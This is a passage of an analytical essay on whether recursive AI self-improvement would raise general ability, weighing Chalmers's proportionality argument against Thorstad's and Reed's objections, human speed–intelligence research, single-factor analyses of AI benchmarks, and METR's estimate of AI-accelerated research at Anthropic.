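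The condition on G is strict. Let $G'(x)$ be the highest value of G that a system $x$ can create in another system. For any two later systems $a$ and $b$ in the series, with $a$ having more G than $b$, the argument requires

$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

If the first machine has $\delta$ times as much G as its human makers, the second can then have at least $\delta$ times as much as the first. The $n$th machine can therefore have at least $\delta^n$ times as much G as the humans. With $\delta = 1.1$, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

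The condition on H is much looser. For any level of H, it only requires that every system with enough G reaches that level. If a hundredfold increase in H needs a thousandfold increase in G, the same series reaches it in 73 generations. H could stay flat for most of that time, or even fall for a while. So a narrow gain that fails to transfer today doesn't refute Chalmers. To defend the growth claim, that narrow gains can't lead to general ones later, a critic has to show that G stops amplifying itself or that H never rises, however high G gets.

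Chalmers weakens the second link further by requiring G to correlate only with the capacity to create systems that have H, not with H itself. He finds it implausible that good machine designers are happier than other people, but somewhat more plausible that they could design happy systems. Designers with that capacity might still choose not to use it.

He also warns that correlations between abilities in humans may not hold in machines, and that a measure of intelligence might correlate well with calculating ability but poorly with wisdom. But he adds that the correlations need to hold only within one type of system, such as a family of architectures, as long as systems of that type can keep creating more of the same type.

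Time-to-solution matters to this argument if it can serve as G. It can't for the puzzle solver that went from 100 seconds to 1, because that program creates no other programs, however fast it runs. The training-code speed-ups that Anthropic measured are better candidates, since faster training code shortens part of the work on the next model. But even there, $G'$ is the best system that a designer can create, however long it takes. In the AIDE² experiment, one improver approached the same final score as its rival in about half the steps. If that result is right, the improver had become faster without increasing its $G'$.

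The proportionality condition also depends on the unit used to measure ability. Chalmers concedes that any measure on which his argument works can almost certainly be rescaled into one on which it fails. Suppose three successive systems solve 10, 100 and 1,000 tasks per hour. Each is ten times as fast as the last. But the same systems score 1, 2 and 3 if speed is measured in orders of magnitude, and the ratio between successive scores falls from 2 to 1.5. Chalmers responds by using only measures that roughly match what people mean by intelligence, so the argument again depends on the definitional claim.

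### Whether the growth would last

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. What he doubts is that self-improvement would stay fast over many generations. He thinks so strong a claim needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect a slowdown:

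- Good ideas get harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- One slow component holds up the rest. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink and the remaining tenth can't, the algorithm can never become more than ten times faster.
- Hardware runs into physical limits. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
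- Ability grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains.

None of these depends on G being general, and they apply equally to programming ability or to speed at a single research task. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. If each generation's gain is half the last, say 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

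Chalmers supported proportionality with the example of Alan Turing. He wrote that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He adds that the example confuses design ability with intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and far worse at designing computers. This second reply complicates any simple account of self-improvement. If people can be strong in one ability and weak in the other, a general gain in intelligence might do little for the design of successors, and better design ability might not improve anything else much.

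Thorstad's case is strongest against growth by a factor of a thousand or more. He accepts that diminishing returns may not matter much to research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His point about linear gains is weaker, because it depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings are based on the odds of winning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) calculates that a player who gains one unit on such a scale has a 73 per cent chance of beating a former equal, and a player who gains two has an 88 per cent chance. The odds are about 2.7 to 1 and 7.3 to 1, so each unit multiplies them by the same factor. Linear growth in rating is therefore exponential growth in odds, and neither rating nor odds is obviously the right measure of ability.

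Thorstad asks his opponents for a plausible metric that does grow exponentially. A well-known candidate is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, which is measured by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the time horizon for software engineering and related research tasks rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. By May 2026 METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and considered its own tasks too short to measure anything longer reliably.

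The hours in a model's time horizon are how long the task takes a human, so the horizon does not measure time-to-solution. One model might finish a two-hour task in five minutes and another might need all night, but both would have a two-hour horizon if they succeeded on such tasks half the time. Making a model ten times faster would leave its horizon unchanged unless it had been running out of time. The horizon is closer to a measure of how many tasks a model can do, with the tasks ordered by length, and those tasks are mainly in software and research. It meets Thorstad's request for exponential growth, but only for that kind of work, and it does not show that doubling the task length doubles intelligence.

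### Speed and general ability in people

In people, mental speed and general ability are correlated. Psychologists usually measure mental speed with tasks so easy that almost everyone gets them right, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin* explains that the measure is the time per correct response, which is time-to-solution for problems with almost no difficulty.

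Reaction time correlates modestly with general intelligence (g). *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* cites a review of 50 years of research, which found correlations with g of −0.22 for simple reaction time and −0.4 when people had to choose between eight responses. The correlations are negative because shorter times go with higher scores. Reaction time therefore accounts for about 5 to 16 per cent of the variation in g. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, someone whose reactions are one standard deviation faster than average would be expected to score about 3 to 6 points above average. Inspection time, which measures how efficiently a person takes in a brief visual display, correlates "moderately highly" with ability scores in meta-analyses, according to *The Lothian Birth Cohort 1936*.

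Some of this may come from how psychologists give the tests. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* found correlations of −0.17 to −0.36 between general processing speed and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. But the reasoning tests had a time limit, which favours fast people regardless of how well they reason, so the true link could be weaker.

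The relationship between speed and intelligence can reverse on harder problems. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* analysed 1,176 young adults. Those with higher intelligence were faster at simple processing but took longer to reach correct answers on a test of visual puzzles. This may be partly because they solved more of the hard puzzles, which take anyone longer. Still, ranking these people by their speed on the puzzles would have partly reversed their order by intelligence.

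Researchers still dispute why speed and g are related. *Binet's Error* describes the older theory by comparing people to computers that all run essentially the same program on easy tasks, but some have faster processors, which help with everything. The main rival theory is that g comes from cognitive control, such as the ability to keep attention on a goal. If the first theory is right, the human correlation depends on people sharing much the same program. AI systems may not share one, and a faster chip in a chess machine, for example, only makes it faster at chess.

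A correlation across people also doesn't show what happens when one person gets faster. Older adults who received speed training in the ACTIVE trial became much quicker at the exercises, but showed little sign of wider benefits specific to that training.

### One factor in AI benchmark scores

Researchers have looked for a machine counterpart of g by treating AI models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, a single factor will account for most of the differences in their scores.

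A gain in one ability does carry others with it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models and found one factor behind their scores on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) examined a small group of models with complete results on five well-known benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used twelve benchmarks, including several that imitate paid professional work. He analysed configurations, each of which was one model at one setting of reasoning effort.

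| Analysis | Test-takers | Benchmarks | Share of total variance on the leading factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |

Krakauer gives 40 to 60 per cent as the typical figure for human tests, so AI models look more uniform than people. The first and third analyses both took their scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so they are not independent.

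#### Why models might rise together

A shared factor could mean that a general ability drives all the models' scores, but it could also appear without one. Suppose four models from 2023 score (15, 15), (15, 25), (25, 15) and (25, 25) on two benchmarks, and four models from 2026 have the same four pairs of scores with 60 points added to each score. The correlation between the benchmarks is zero within either year, but 0.97 across all eight models. The two abilities may have nothing in common except that developers improved both between 2023 and 2026.

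Real models' abilities can improve together for reasons other than the passage of time. Larger models have usually had more data and computing power, which helps with almost everything. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that companies optimise them against known benchmarks. Unlike language models, people who take an intelligence test are not successive versions of one another and were not designed to pass it.

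Attempts to remove these influences weaken the factor but do not eliminate it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concludes that the dominant factor in one large set of scores appears to be a proxy for model size. Zhu reports that removing the effect of size from those scores lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu adjusted for release date instead, because companies rarely publish the size of their latest models. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for this change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so its size is very uncertain. After the adjustment, a standard test for the number of factors still supported only one.

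The remaining correlation could reflect general ability, or training methods and data shared by models of the same date and size. Factor analysis can't separate these explanations. Chalmers might not need it to, since he needs the correlation only within one type of system, such as large language models trained on broad data. But the correlation arose while developers were improving many abilities at once, and selecting on one narrow reward would change the process that produced it.

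Krakauer found some sign of such a change over time. On four benchmarks, the leading component explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release models specialised for reasoning. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, as he acknowledges. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a smaller second component in its own data, though it was only borderline significant. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, models that score high on this component are good at working through tasks with tools and worse at vision and mathematics.

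The choice of benchmarks limits all these results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes the single factor partly to a fault in current testing, which is that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Zhu also found that a single factor doesn't fully explain the scores. The average of the other benchmarks predicted 77 per cent of the variance in held-out scores on the professional tasks, and a three-factor summary predicted 81 per cent. The three-factor summary did better with linear prediction methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

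#### What the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the single factor into a working measure. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one "general capability" scale, so that it can compare models released years apart. Each benchmark gets an S-shaped curve, which has this general form:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

$C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. $D$ and $a$ vary by benchmark, but a model's single $C$ is supposed to determine its expected score on every benchmark.

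Epoch AI justifies this by pointing out that models rank similarly on different benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between rankings was 0.73, and it was nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same category (0.79). Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks spanning many years will show higher correlations, because models released years apart perform differently on almost any task.

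The index therefore can't establish that a gain was general. If a model improves only on the coding benchmarks, its fitted $C$ still rises, though by less than if it had improved on every benchmark. The mismatch with the other benchmarks shows up as error around the curve. Readers who want to know whether a gain was broad have to look at the separate scores.

### Whether automated research would only raise test scores

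In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) thinks that this problem would become acute if AI systems took over AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed doesn't deny that AI could automate AI research, or that superintelligence is possible. In Chalmers's terms, he accepts that G might grow but doubts that H would follow while the systems stayed inside a data centre.

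Reed argues that AI models become good at what they practise, and that this explains why their abilities are so uneven. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, whose engineers each spend about a week correcting a single failure in a leading model. If training generalised widely, he says, AI companies wouldn't need to add skills one at a time.

Reed adds that for most tasks, the data needed for practice do not exist. The internet contains an enormous amount of code, which is a direct record of the work. It also contains plenty of advice about negotiating or running a company, but few records of the steps involved. Reed compares learning from such advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Without the right data, automated researchers could only optimise the tests they had, and could not check whether a higher score meant better performance outside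 those tests. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that an automatic grader accepted.

One reply is that better algorithms could learn from far less data. Reed doubts that past progress supports this, since he attributes much of that progress to better data. More fundamentally, he argues that where no data exists, even a much more efficient algorithm has nothing to learn from. He gives a similar answer to the suggestion that AI systems could simulate the missing experience. To simulate a market, for instance, they would need to know what its customers will prefer, which nobody knows until the customers choose.

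A stronger reply, based on continual learning, is that a system doesn't need practice data in advance if it can learn quickly once deployed, as people do in a new job. On this view, researchers in a data centre would only have to invent a very good way of learning. Reed answers that they couldn't tell which learning method was best without testing the methods on a realistic and varied set of problems.

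That answer requires more than is necessary, because a laboratory can select a learning method on some kinds of problem and test it on others, as ARC-AGI-3 does with its private games. Four months after Reed wrote, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on games that came without instructions. That score and the gains in programming and science after training on mathematics alone are evidence against a strict version of his first premise. But the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, so success at them doesn't show that the same learning would work in a negotiation, where feedback is slow and the other side adapts. Reed's argument is most convincing for work of that kind, though he admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess.

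Chalmers answered a similar objection in 2012. Some critics held that intelligence depends on having a body or a culture, and he replied in *The Singularity* that AI could have these too, through a robot body among other intelligent systems or a simulated environment. His reply defends the possibility of an intelligence explosion over decades or centuries, the timescale he had in mind, but it doesn't answer Reed's claim about speed. If AI systems have to gather experience from the real world, they may still reach an explosion, but not within a year of automating their own development.

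### Evidence from AI laboratories

Until recently, companies' own estimates were almthe only evidence available. Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its September 2026 report on its Opus 5.5 model, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On 5 November METR published a larger figure, after studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff over about 11 weeks.

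The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI.

Gains in the models' ability to do AI research appear to have led to faster gains in the next models. This is the best evidence so far that an ability in AI systems can serve as Chalmers's G. Thorstad doubts that the process will sustain itself, and one year of acceleration doesn't show that it will, but METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

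It is much weaker evidence about H. The measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also assumes a single capability. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caveat that the acceleration might hold only for "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and not for "messy" ones. Reed's argument predicts that scores on gradable tasks should speed up while messier abilities lag behind. METR's main figure is consistent with that prediction, but also with both speeding up, as they should if he is wrong.

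Outsiders can't fully check the figure because Anthropic redacted parts of the report and much of the evidence comes from models it has not released. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could still support the view that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. He also says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking less likely. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but adds that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

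Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the overall speed-up of 1.9. They may have overestimated their gains, and they had the model for only part of the year. Both numbers could also be right, because how fast a person completes a task is a poor guide to the pace of the whole process. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

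*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a smaller study, directly tested the messier part of research. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished, and the papers' original authors graded the results.

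The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Two papers are a very small sample, authors may prefer work that resembles their own, and the agents predate the models behind METR's latest figures. Even so, these systems could run experiments well, but in 2026 that gain had not yet brought enough ability to learn anything worth knowing from them.

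This is consistent with METR's findings, because human researchers at Anthropic remained in control and most of the acceleration came from their use of AI as an assistant. McCandlish's summary of the report is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The researchers supplied the judgement that the agents in the two case studies lacked. So at present, researchers and models working together are amplifying their joint capacity, and models that improve only at the well-specified part of the work can speed up the whole without getting any better at the rest.
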